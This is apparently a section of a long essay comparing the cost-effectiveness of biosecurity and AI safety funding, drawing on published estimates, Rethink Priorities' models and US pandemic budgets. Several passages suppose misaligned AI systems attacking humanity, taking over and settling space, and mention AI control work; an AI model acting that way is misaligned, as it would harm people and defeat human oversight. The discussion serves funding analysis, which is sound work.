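The World Bank had estimated that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this spending over a century, at a cost of about $250 billion. They assumed it would reduce extinction risk by only 1 per cent, because an attacker would probably design the pathogen to get past medicine. The 1 per cent figure is not based on a trial or model.

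| Source of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per year of life, counting future generations | Cost per year of life, discounting the future at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05–2% | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Past terrorism and war | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

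The costs in the third column look low because they count the roughly 10^16 years of life that would be lost to extinction if Earth would otherwise have supported 10 billion people for more than a million years. The last column mostly leaves out those future lives, and only its survey estimate is below the roughly $100,000 that rich countries will pay for a year of healthy life.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used these figures to set priorities within biosecurity. They concluded that preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing small attacks. The programme's $250 billion cost cancels out of that comparison because the same programme addresses both risks. Others have since used the figure to compare biosecurity with AI, where it doesn't cancel out. The programme also pays for ordinary health systems, not hardening.

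### From $104,000 to $1,000 per life

In 2022, Eli Lifland asked whether someone who cares only about people alive today should still put existential risk first. He took the 2017 programme, replaced its risk estimates with Toby Ord's 3 per cent, and counted 8 billion lives:

$250 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.03 × 0.01) = about $104,000 per life saved

That would make biosecurity a poor buy next to GiveWell's recommended charities, which he took to save a life for about $4,500. But Lifland's summary table gives a much lower figure for biology:

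| Cause | Cost per life saved | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | 80,000 Hours' estimate that another $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1%, applied for 30 years to Ord's 10% risk |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | the $104,000 above, reduced about a hundredfold |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | an assumption that $25 billion would cut a 40% risk by 1%, with 5 billion deaths at stake |
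| Existential risk in general | $125–$1,250 | a proposed funding threshold |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell |

The hundredfold reduction is Lifland's judgement. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had called their estimate conservative, so he supposed that the true cost might be 10 to 100 times lower. He chose 100 because he thought work against the worst pandemics probably also prevents deaths in less severe ones.

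That reason isn't enough to justify Lifland's final figure. *Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness* (Grilo 2024) estimates from past death tolls that a dollar of preparedness saves 0.00236 years of healthy life. GiveWell's charities saved about four times as much per dollar. If saving a life adds about 37 healthy years, Grilo's estimate comes to about $16,000 per life. Adding that benefit to Lifland's first calculation lowers the cost from $104,000 to about $14,000, which is still 14 times his final figure.

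Choosing projects well could explain more of the gap. Ben Todd has estimated that the best measurable projects in a field are 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the average one, and that including projects nobody can measure in advance adds another factor of 2 to 10. Vasco Grilo took the middle of both ranges and got a factor of about 25, which alone would reduce $104,000 to about $4,200. Another forum user replied that one can't estimate the cost-effectiveness of good biosecurity projects by scaling up from the average, because many past projects, probably including the typical one, made the world less safe.

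The AI figure depends just as much on judgement. Lifland couldn't tell whether 80,000 Hours meant that the money would remove a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage point. He assumed a hundredth, which gave a cost of $375; a whole percentage point would have given $37.50. The 30 years were also his guess. He knew of people working on AI risk who thought the risk was much easier to reduce, but he discounted their views, partly because believing in one's own work helps with motivation.

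In Lifland's table, a 1 per cent cut in AI risk costs $3 billion at $375 per life, and a 1 per cent cut in biological risk costs $2.4 billion at $1,000 per life. The same proportional cut is therefore about equally expensive in both fields, and AI has the lower cost per life because Ord's risk estimate for it is about three times larger. In effect, the estimates include almost no advantage for biology as the more neglected field. Lifland warned that many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

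### The same estimates in one unit

A microprobability is a one-in-a-million absolute reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, each one saves 8,000 lives on average, so the cost per microprobability is 8,000 times the cost per life. The 2017 programme removes 1 per cent of a 3 per cent risk, which is 0.03 percentage points, or 300 microprobabilities, at about $830 million each.

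| Estimate | Field | Cost per microprobability |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 programme, at a 3% risk | Biology | $830 million |
| GiveWell's charities, for the same number of lives | Global health | $36 million |
| Lifland | Biology | $8 million |
| Lifland | AI | $3 million |
| Impact List | AI | $1.2 million |
| Four pillars, if $1 billion halves a 2% risk | Biology | $0.1 million |

The $1.2 million comes from a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the good their donations do. Its creator described it in *Introducing Impact List* (2026). The site's default estimate of the cost of saving a life through AI safety is $137, the lowest of its 28 causes.

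The estimates of $830 million per microprobability for biosecurity and $1.2 million for AI safety measure different things, so their ratio does not show that AI safety is about 700 times as cost-effective. The $830 million is the average cost over a century-long programme for every country's health system, and most of that programme's benefits are unrelated to extinction. The $1.2 million is for a donation to a specialist organisation. If a well-chosen $2.5 billion could achieve a third of the whole programme's reduction in extinction risk, biosecurity would cost $25 million per microprobability, and the gap would shrink to about 20-fold.

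The AI side of the ratio is no more reliable. Language models produced most of Impact List's estimates by synthesising existing analyses, many of them by effective altruists. The site's creator admits that users can't see the prompts and that he has no reputation as a researcher. The site also doesn't separate average from marginal returns, or account for whether one donor's money displaces another's. Other published work on AI safety, by researchers who mainly study food supplies after disasters, gave a median of $2.5 million for the three-billionth dollar spent. The two estimates are close, but their agreement is weak reassurance because both draw on a small community's opinions about how much research helps.

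The last row of the table assumes that the claims in Snyder-Beattie's plan are correct. Half of a 2 per cent risk is 10,000 microprobabilities, which would cost $100,000 each at a total of $1 billion. That is 1/8,000 of the figure derived from his 2017 paper and 1/12 of Impact List's figure for AI. But $1 billion doesn't cover everything the plan needs, and if the full cost were $100 billion, each microprobability would cost $10 million. The published estimates for biology are therefore both above and below those for AI, and one can support or rebut the objection by choosing among them.

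### Thresholds, diminishing returns and people alive today

One reader of Lifland's table objected to its row for existential risk in general. The row's $125 to $1,250 per life comes from a proposed fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. That is what someone would be willing to pay, and it doesn't show that any project could achieve the reduction for that amount. Similarly, if GiveWell offered to fund any charity that saves a life for $500, the offer wouldn't show that such a charity exists. Another reader replied that the price makes sense even if one counts only present lives, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

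*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ten ways to set such a price. It treats randomised trials as impossible, accepts expert intuition only in moderation and doesn't really recommend copying other funders. That objection doesn't apply to the rows for AI and biology, which at least start from a guess about what money achieves.

Todd thought that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is probably very cost-effective, but that the world will spend at least tens of billions over the coming decades, and later donations may do 10 to 100 times less good. He suggested that removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion and the next $100 billion or more, which is $1 million and then at least $10 million in the common unit. Lifland wasn't sure that AI had any easy wins to begin with, since the field hadn't settled on its basic methods. Todd's best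 guess was logarithmic returns throughout, perhaps with slightly increasing returns for the first $100 million or the first 100 people. If returns do increase early on, that matters most for hardening, which has so few people.

A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* makes the same point about people. The post gave alignment researchers a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster in some scenarios and divided that by the expected number of researchers. The commenter pointed out that this gives the average researcher's impact, and that an additional researcher adds less, because 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would.

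Lifland's $375 is out of date because spending has grown. Todd estimated that yearly spending on the top priorities across all existential risks was less than $300 million when he wrote. The main AI safety funders alone expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, at least six times as much. If returns are logarithmic, the equivalent figure is now more than $2,250. The cost for biosecurity has risen too, and the ratio between the two costs has probably changed little, because Coefficient Giving's spending grew at least fivefold in biosecurity and about sixfold in AI safety between 2024 and 2026.

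Another commenter noted that Lifland's method overstates the benefit to people alive today, because most of them will die of other causes over the next century. If they have about 45 years left on average, about 45 per cent of them will be alive at a randomly chosen moment in the next 100 years, which raises the $104,000 estimate to about $230,000. The correction hardly affects a risk that arrives within 15 years, since most people alive today will still be alive then. For someone who counts only present people and expects AI to become dangerous soon, it therefore improves the cost-effectiveness of AI work relative to biosecurity by up to a factor of two. The correction does not apply for anyone who also counts future people.

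### Thorstad's doubts

David Thorstad has criticised the 2017 paper for valuing extinction as though humanity would otherwise be sure to survive for a million years. Other catastrophes might end it first. Let r be the total risk of extinction per century and b the biological part. If the programme removes 1 per cent of b in this century only, the expected gain is:

10^12 × 0.01 × b ÷ r years of life

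Here 10^12 is the number of years that 10 billion people live in a century, and 1 ÷ r is roughly how many centuries humanity lasts. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity lasts about five centuries instead of 10,000, so saving a year of life costs 2,000 times as much. With the survey's risk estimates, the cost per year of life rises from $0.13–$5 to $250–$10,000. (Thorstad's own table stops at $1,000, because it gives the survey's lower estimate as 0.5 per cent instead of 0.05.) Thorstad compares the cost with $50 to $200 for the best global health charities.

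Grilo replied that most of the value of preventing extinction comes from futures in which the danger passes. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in each of the next three centuries and then falls to zero. Cutting it by 0.01 percentage points this century raises humanity's chance of surviving all three by about 0.008 percentage points, so most of the benefit lasts. Another commenter calculated that a 10 per cent chance of the risk falling to zero would reduce the value of preventing extinction only tenfold. Thorstad accepted that his corrections matter less if the danger is brief, but said they still have some effect.

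The dispute over how long humanity's future will last determines whether biosecurity is more cost-effective than malaria nets. It matters much less when comparing biosecurity with alignment research, because a shorter future lowers the value of preventing a pandemic or an AI catastrophe by the same factor. However, aligned AI might end the period of high risk, in which case a one-in-a-million reduction in risk through alignment would be worth more than the same reduction through respirators.

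Thorstad's other doubt is about b, since he has seen little evidence for existential risk from biology. This doubt does affect the choice, because with the laboratory estimate from 2017 in place of Ord's 3 per cent, the health programme costs at least $310 billion per microprobability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued, however, that when someone calculates a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong usually makes the real risk higher. Their laboratory and terrorism estimates also rely on historical data, which leave out the possibility that new technology will make such weapons much easier to build.

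A rough model of a protective-equipment project, revised on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the cost of reducing a risk depends on the risk's assumed size. The project costs $10 million to $50 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, it removes 0.5 to 5 per cent of a risk that lies between 0.0002 and 3 per cent. With middling values for cost and effect, removing a microprobability of risk costs about $95,000 at the top of the risk range and about $1.4 billion at the bottom. Impact List's cost estimate for AI lies between the two. Someone who shares Thorstad's view should therefore prefer alignment research by a very wide margin, unless they are equally sceptical about AI risk, which also has no historical record.

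### What Jones would spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimated how much the United States should be willing to pay, starting from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

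His basic formula multiplies three numbers:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the same as f in the earlier model. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1 per cent and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the answer is 1.8 per cent.

In the full model's baseline, half of the risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, and the average best level of spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In January 2026, he told Gilson (2026), a writer at Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His minimum of 1 per cent of GDP would be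 more than $310 billion a year.

The baseline in the March 2025 version of the paper doesn't seem to pass Jones's own test. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 a year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The likely cause is a mismatch of units, since the model treats ten years of income as one unit of spending but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. On the baseline assumptions, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending on that scale could still be worthwhile, because Jones counts only American lives and, in the baseline, no future generations.

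His effectiveness figures are also assumptions. The baseline works out to about $15 billion per microprobability, more than 10,000 times Impact List's price. These two estimates for AI therefore differ by far more than the 700-fold gap between AI and biology.

Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, took Jones's result to mean that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the world spent on AI safety in 2024, which they estimated at just over $100 million. Jones's lowest figure is still about 170 times the $1.8 billion expected from the main funders in 2026. A commenter objected that GiveWell's charities save lives for about $5,000 each, while Jones values a life at $10 million, about 2,000 times as much. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure.

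That reply is a good one for a government, and it also applies to pandemics. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more public spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman's figures imply that the United States should pay up to about $1.65 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk, even if it counts only American lives and values each at $5 million. The 2017 health programme, at $830 million for the same reduction, would pass that test, though a philanthropist comparing it with malaria nets should reject it.

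Jones compares spending on AI risk with ordinary consumption, not with spending on biosecurity, so his result can't show whether AI risk or biosecurity should get the next dollar. He also draws the boundary between the two differently from the funders. One of his two examples of AI risk is a malicious person who uses AI to invent a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox, so a stockpile of respirators would count as spending on AI risk under his definition.

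## Two models in which value judgements decide the ranking

People who agreed on every cost and probability in those estimates could still rank AI safety and biosecurity differently, because they might disagree about how much to fear a project that backfires or how far into the future to count effects. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, has built models in which users can set these values. A series of posts about alien civilisations argues that preventing human extinction matters much less than people usually think.

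### How the 2023 model simulates a project

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a cost-effectiveness model that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each uncertain input instead of a single number. The software then draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges and works out what would happen in each. For a project against existential risk, a run goes roughly like this:

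1. A random draw decides whether the project has any effect at all.
2. If it does, another draw decides whether it lowers the risk or backfires and raises it.
3. The software raises or lowers the yearly risk by some proportion for a few decades. After that, the project has no further effect on the risk.
4. Further draws decide whether a catastrophe happens anyway and whether humanity survives it.
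5. If the project changed the outcome, the software counts the years of human life gained or lost, up to a cut-off date. The default cut-off is 1,000 years away, with the population limited to what Earth can support.

The result is the average over all the runs. These were the default inputs and results for a very large AI project and a small set of biological ones:

| | AI misalignment "megaproject" | Portfolio of biological risk projects |
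|---|---|---|
| Budget | $8–28 billion | $15–30 million |
| Chance of no effect | 97.3% | 60% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 70% | 70% |
| Years of healthy life saved per $1,000 | 154 | 132 |
| The same, without the most extreme 0.1% of runs | 27 | 0 |
| Runs in which the project changed nothing | over 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Range of scores across attitudes to risk | −56 to 154 | 0 to 132 |

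The AI project fails at the first step in 97.3 per cent of runs. The biological projects have some effect in 40 per cent of runs, but fewer than one in 400 of those runs ends differently because of them. Rethink Priorities assumed that the yearly risk is fairly low and that no single project removes much of it. So in most runs the catastrophe never happens, and in most of the others it happens despite the project. A project may still be worth funding even if it makes no difference in most runs.

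The score for biology therefore comes from fewer than 150 of the 150,000 runs. If 70 per cent of those succeeded and the rest backfired by the same amount, chance would typically move the average by at least a fifth from one batch of runs to the next. The AI project leads by about a sixth, so running the software again could reverse the order.

Small changes to the inputs could reverse it too. A project's score is proportional to its chance of having an effect, so one can rescale the results above without a new simulation:

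- If the AI project's chance of no effect were 97.7 per cent instead of 97.3, its score would fall to about 131.
- If its effects were good 67 per cent of the time instead of 70, its score would also fall to about 131, provided that a backfire does as much harm as a success does good.
- If the biological projects' chance of no effect were 53 per cent instead of 60, their score would rise to about 155.

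Other changes would favour AI. A commenter on the launch post noted that the AI megaproject was more likely to fail than a small AI project in the same software, which seems backwards. Rethink Priorities' staff agreed, said they would probably update it, and warned that all the defaults "should be taken lightly". If the megaproject had a 10 per cent chance of some effect, it would score about 570, more than four times the biology project's score. The defaults are therefore almost no evidence about which field is better. They also compare a project far larger than the whole AI safety field's yearly budget with one smaller than Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, and neither project's score shows what the next dollar would do.

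### Attitudes to risk and to the future

Someone who wants the highest average result would rank the AI project slightly ahead, and someone who ignores the most extreme runs would rank it far ahead, by 27 to 0. But someone who weighs harm much more heavily than good could give the AI project a negative score, while the biological projects never score below zero. This is probably because the AI project costs about 800 times as much, so it changes the outcome more often, for better or worse.

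How much risk aversion is reasonable is a matter of judgement. Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, set the "moderate" level using her own intuition and a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if the chance was above 5 per cent. A 1 per cent chance would also save 10 people on average.

The cut-off date drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter thought the defaults undervalued work for the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20, because humanity, if it survives the present dangers, could go on to have the equivalent of 10^70 happy human lives. Staff replied that users can move the cut-off and change the assumed speed at which humans settle other stars. Another commenter objected that a future of that size is possible only if the risk of extinction is tiny in every later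 century.

This dispute, like Thorstad's doubts about how long humanity will last, hardly affects the choice between AI and biology. A longer future probably favours AI a little, because the model also counts catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. These matter less relative to extinction as the future gets longer, and Snyder-Beattie thinks pathogens are unlikely to kill everyone directly.

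### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a later model to divide donations. This model treats AI and biology separately, with AI money going to Longview's Frontier AI Fund and biosecurity money to Sentinel Bio. Another Longview fund covers nuclear weapons. The software allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowers each fund's score as it receives more, so biosecurity competes with AI safety, global health and animal welfare at every step.

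Animal welfare received 46 per cent at launch, according to a commenter on the announcement. Global health also received a share, so AI, biology and nuclear risk together received less than 54 per cent. Rethink Priorities' *Cross Cause Fund: Our First Distribution Round* reports that the fund has paid out just over $700,000. At the launch shares, the three funds for catastrophic risks received less than about $380,000, a tiny amount compared with Coefficient Giving's grants. If the software dropped Sentinel Bio and divided its share proportionally among the other funds, less than 54 cents of each dollar would go to AI.

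The model combines 14 worldviews. Each is a set of answers to questions such as how much a chicken's suffering counts and how much to avoid long shots, and is weighted by how plausible Rethink Priorities finds it. Under five of them, which have 30 per cent of the weight, effects more than 100 years from now don't count, on the ground that nobody can predict whether they will be good or bad. Preventing extinction is then worth only the lives it saves in the next century.

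According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, beliefs about animals, risk and the unpredictability of the far future affect the result at least as much as cost-effectiveness does. But these beliefs mostly determine how much money goes to catastrophic risks as a whole, while the division between AI and biology depends more on the size of each risk. *Methodology* warns that small changes in how the total extinction risk is split among AI, biology and nuclear weapons can shift large parts of the allocation. The fund's home page, *Cross-Cause Fund*, gives the same reason for having less confidence in this split than in the others. Anyone who cites the fund's split as evidence for or against the objection is therefore mostly citing an estimate of the two risks.

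Distrust of very large benefits, an attitude to risk found in some worldviews, could still affect the split. The software can represent this distrust by discounting the top 2.5 per cent of simulated results. In the 2023 results, every run in which either project did any good would fall within that 2.5 per cent.

The launch version also reduced the value of everything except AI safety by 40 per cent, to allow for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or makes the other work pointless. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, chose the figure after asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, and called it an approximation. When a commenter suggested it was too low, Davis replied that even a 90 per cent discount would give AI little more money, because worldviews averse to long shots remain so however bad the alternatives become. Catastrophic risks as a whole would receive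 less, since the discount also applies to biology and nuclear weapons.

A uniform discount fits hardening poorly, because hardening might prevent some of the AI catastrophes that the discount allows for. Rethink Priorities' staff noted that wider access to protective equipment may affect AI risk itself, and that later versions might treat biology differently. In the earlier illustration, biology accounts for 2 points of risk, and hardening could also remove 2.5 points of AI takeover risk. The 40 per cent discount reduces the 2 points to 1.2. Adding the 2.5 points at full value makes 3.7, about three times as much. The current version has a separate multiplier for each fund, which may be above 1, so a donor who believes in hardening against AI can now use it to reflect that view.

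### If other civilisations would settle space anyway

Much of the case for preventing extinction rests on the enormous number of people who might one day live among the stars. The existence neutrality hypothesis is the idea that the universe would lose little of this value if humanity never left Earth. Its main presentation is a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which rests the idea on two premises:

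- Other civilisations would eventually take about 84 per cent of the resources that humanity's descendants would have used.
- Those civilisations would do about 90 per cent as much good with each unit of resources.

Multiplying the two gives about 75 per cent. If humanity died out, the universe would therefore lose only about a quarter of the value that humanity would have created, so preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it would be in an empty universe.

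The 84 per cent depends on a controversial view about decisions. The author assumes that exact copies of a person elsewhere in the universe make the same choices, and that the person should count the effects of all of them. Roughly, a choice then matters most in universes with many copies, which probably also contain many other civilisations. Someone who counts only the effects of their own action has less reason to expect so much competition from other civilisations.

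The author calls the 90 per cent figure a guess, with a range from 25 to 200 per cent. At 25 per cent, preventing extinction would lose only about a fifth of its value. At 200 per cent, human extinction would be an improvement, because the aliens would use the resources much better.

The calculation also assumes that only the total amount of welfare in the universe matters. The welfare of aliens does not compensate the eight billion people whom a pandemic would kill, so anyone who wants to save those people for their own sake has no reason to apply the discount to their lives. There is no reason to apply it at all under the five worldviews in the Cross-Cause Fund that ignore the distant future.

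The series uses grant figures to argue that a 75 per cent discount on the importance of work on extinction risks other than AI could significantly change how funders divide their money. In 2024, Open Philanthropy spent 4.0 per cent of its grant money on biosecurity and 18.4 per cent on AI, so biosecurity received 22 per cent as much as AI. A further 15.7 per cent went to building the field of catastrophic risk, and about half of those grants, by number, were for AI. Adding half of that money to the AI total lowers biosecurity's ratio to about 15 per cent. For all work on extinction risks other than AI, the series gives a range from 16 per cent of AI safety grants (the 2024 figure) to 50 per cent (the average for 2022 to 2024).

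The series also compares the value of the two kinds of work. In its optimistic scenario, where humanity has a 50 per cent chance of aligning superintelligent AI, work against nuclear and biological extinction does 56 per cent as much good as the same effort in alignment, or 14 per cent after the discount. These scores leave out how much money each field already has. They also use a 25 per cent chance that no civilisation from Earth ever settles space, far more than the 2 per cent risk from biology at Cotra's midpoint. The discount is therefore more useful than the scores.

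The hypothesis also changes priorities within AI safety. Alignment keeps its full value because it improves the civilisation that humanity builds. AI control, which tries to keep misaligned AIs from doing damage, may lose some of its value, as may work to prevent misuse. One objection is that the hypothesis changes little if somebody from Earth is almost certain to settle space. The author replies that an AI needs less ability to destroy humanity than to destroy it and survive, so an early attacker might well leave an empty planet.

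### Whether the discount covers an AI takeover

The 75 per cent discount applies to events that leave nobody on Earth able to settle space. An AI that wins might settle space itself and take resources that other civilisations would have used better. The series' author does not make the following inference from its formula.

In the optimistic scenario, two thirds of the civilisations that spread from Earth are aligned. If an aligned one is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0, their average value is 0.67. If nobody spreads from Earth, other civilisations produce 75 per cent of that value, or 0.50.

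| What a defence prevents | Value if it happens | Gain from preventing it | Gain in an otherwise empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen wipes out humanity | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| An AI wins, then dies out or stays on Earth | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| An AI wins and settles space | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last kind of takeover gets no discount. The series assumes that half of misaligned AIs would settle space, so the average discount for preventing a takeover is about 38 per cent instead of 75.

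This changes the earlier budget calculation less than one might expect from the headline figure. Biology's 2 points of risk shrink to 0.5, and AI's 25 points shrink to about 15.6. The balanced budget for biosecurity falls from 8 to about 3 per cent of the AI safety budget, which strongly supports the objection. But if hardening also removes 2.5 points of takeover risk, that reduction shrinks only to about 1.6 points, and the balanced ratio falls from 18 to 13 per cent. Coefficient Giving's actual ratio in 2025 was 19 per cent. On these numbers, reducing takeover risk would account for about three quarters of the value of biodefence, up from just over half. The existence neutrality hypothesis therefore weakens the ordinary case for preventing pandemics much more than the case for hardening against AI.

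The share of AIs that would settle space is uncertain. It may be lower among the AIs that respirators could stop, because hardening works best against weak attackers, which may be the least able to survive without people. But the AI in Snyder-Beattie's gamble plans to rebuild after its attack, and the AIs in Greenblatt's industrial-base scenario have their own factories before they attack. Either could presumably reach space eventually.

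On this view, hardening could even do harm. Suppose respirators stop a weak AI that would have left an empty planet, and ten years later a stronger misaligned AI takes over and spreads through the galaxy. By the series' numbers, the outcome is then worth nothing instead of 0.50. The series' author raises the same worry about AI control but thinks control work is unlikely to do more harm than good overall.

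The argument for moving money from biosecurity to alignment depends most of all on the value of a misaligned AI's civilisation. The series uses zero as a middle position. Greenblatt has argued that the value might be positive, while Kokotajlo has raised the possibility that it would be negative. If such a civilisation were worth as much as an alien one, preventing a takeover would get the same 75 per cent discount as preventing a pandemic, and the hypothesis would give no reason to move money between the two fields.

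## United States pandemic budgets: could the public pay instead?

A government can justify buying respirators without appealing to the far future, because ordinary outbreaks kill its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley argued that the cost-benefit rules governments already use would justify a good deal of protection. If the American government bought the protection that philanthropists now pay for, philanthropists could fund alignment research instead without making anyone less safe. How realistic that is depends on what the government already buys and how reliably it pays.

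### What the federal government spends

Most of the relevant money goes through the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Its preparedness office, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), runs four main programmes. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take drugs, vaccines and tests through the late stages of development. Project BioShield buys the finished products, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them. A pandemic influenza programme keeps vaccine factories ready. In its operating plan, ASPR (2026) lists a total of $3.2 billion for the four programmes in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September.

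The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for research, but most of their work is not on pandemics. The Department of Defense asked for $1.61 billion in 2026 for its chemical and biological defence programme and $708 million for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, both of which also deal with non-biological weapons.

The ASPR figures below come mostly from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). The CDC and NIH totals come from ASPPH, an association of schools of public health, and cover everything the two agencies do.

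| $ million | 2025 | 2026 proposal | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPR, total | 3,628 | 2,826 | 3,693 | 3,337 |
| BARDA | 1,015 | 654 | 1,050 | 760 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 725 | 850 | 725 |
| CDC | 9,166 | 4,321 | 9,148 | 484 less |
| NIH | 46,801 | 27,915 | 47,216 | 3,700 less |

The 2026 proposal would also have abolished ASPR and moved most of its work elsewhere. Congress kept the office and gave HHS $116.4 billion in discretionary funding, compared with the $84.0 billion the president requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

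One commentator read the 2026 proposal as a cut of $361 million to BARDA, or about 36 per cent. That may be too high. The proposal would have left BARDA with $654 million, the same amount as in the 2027 request, which moves about $106 million of BARDA's staff costs to a different budget line. Counting those costs, the 2027 request cuts BARDA by $290 million, not $396 million. If the 2026 proposal moved staff costs in the same way, its real cut was about $255 million, or 25 per cent. Congress instead gave BARDA $35 million more than the year before.

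Congress hasn't agreed on the 2027 budget. The budget request would cut $277 million from hospital preparedness and related programmes, and add $325 million, mostly for a reserve of drug ingredients. The House Appropriations Committee has instead proposed an extra $105 million for developing and buying countermeasures. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

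### A small percentage of a large budget

Philanthropic biosecurity money is small compared with these sums. The $150 million that Coefficient Giving had committed in 2026 by early September is 4.7 per cent of the budget for ASPR's four programmes. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, covers more agencies. It reports that if funding stays flat, ASPR, the CDC, the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration will have about $20 billion for countermeasures and preparedness over three years. That is $6.7 billion a year, so a 2.2 per cent increase would match Coefficient Giving's total. Even if all philanthropists together gave $300 million, a 4.5 per cent increase would match it.

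Ordinary budget disputes involve larger amounts than Coefficient Giving's total. In 2026, Congress gave ASPR $867 million more than the president requested, a difference nearly six times that total.

Counting public money would change the earlier comparisons of AI and biosecurity budgets, which included only philanthropy. Using the midpoint risk estimates, biosecurity should get 8 per cent as much as AI safety, or about $144 million against the $1.8 billion that the main AI funders expect to give in 2026. If the whole $6.7 billion counted, biosecurity would have nearly 50 times its balanced share. But most of that money shouldn't count, because a flu vaccine factory, for example, does little against a pathogen designed to evade vaccines.

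Suppose 2 per cent of United States pandemic budgets helps in the worst cases. That adds $134 million to Coefficient Giving's $150 million, which brings biosecurity funding to about 16 per cent of AI safety funding. This is twice the balanced share, but slightly less than the 18 per cent that would be right if biodefence also removed a tenth of AI risk. If 5 per cent helps, the ratio is 27 per cent, and the objection holds whether or not biodefence reduces AI risk. Counting what AI companies spend on their own safety research would lower these ratios. The 2 and 5 per cent are guesses, but they show that a small amount of useful public money would undermine the claim that biosecurity is neglected.

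### Why a government is the natural buyer

Much of pandemic protection is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. A wastewater laboratory that spots a new virus early warns the whole country, so few people have a reason to pay for it themselves. A respirator is partly a private good because it protects its wearer, but if the wearer runs a power station, it also protects strangers, and her employer can't charge them for that protection.

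Public biosecurity spending also protects against natural disease. More than 70 people in the United States have caught H5N1 bird flu since spring 2022. A report from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, estimates that infectious disease has caused about seven times as many American casualties as war. It also estimates that making natural infections harmless would bring economic benefits of close to $1 trillion a year. A finance ministry could justify the spending by these benefits alone, although a donor who cares only about human extinction should give them almost no weight.

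Government programmes also operate at a scale that no foundation could easily match. The national stockpile holds $11.9 billion of goods. The 30 million respirators in Snyder-Beattie's plan would cost less than $500 million, about 4 per cent of that. The stockpile's staff also work with drug regulators to extend the shelf life of what they hold, and the influenza programme pays to keep factories able to make 660 million doses of vaccine antigen within six months.

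The smallpox vaccine is the best precedent for public spending on respirators. The last death from smallpox was in 1978, yet after the attacks of 2001 the American government bought enough vaccine for everyone in the country. It is still buying, and the 2027 BioShield request includes more smallpox vaccines and treatments. Some of the stock proved useful against mpox, a related disease. Advocates of respirators are asking for more or less the same thing, that the government pay to protect the population against a disease no one has.

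### What public buyers choose

Unlike the worst cases, smallpox was a disease that doctors knew and already had a vaccine for. BARDA and BioShield direct their money at 17 threats that the Department of Homeland Security has identified, including chemical and nuclear ones. A threat on the list can receive a great deal of money. In 2021, congressional investigators found that nearly half of the stockpile's budget had gone to one anthrax vaccine for a decade. The vaccine's price had risen by 800 per cent since 1998.

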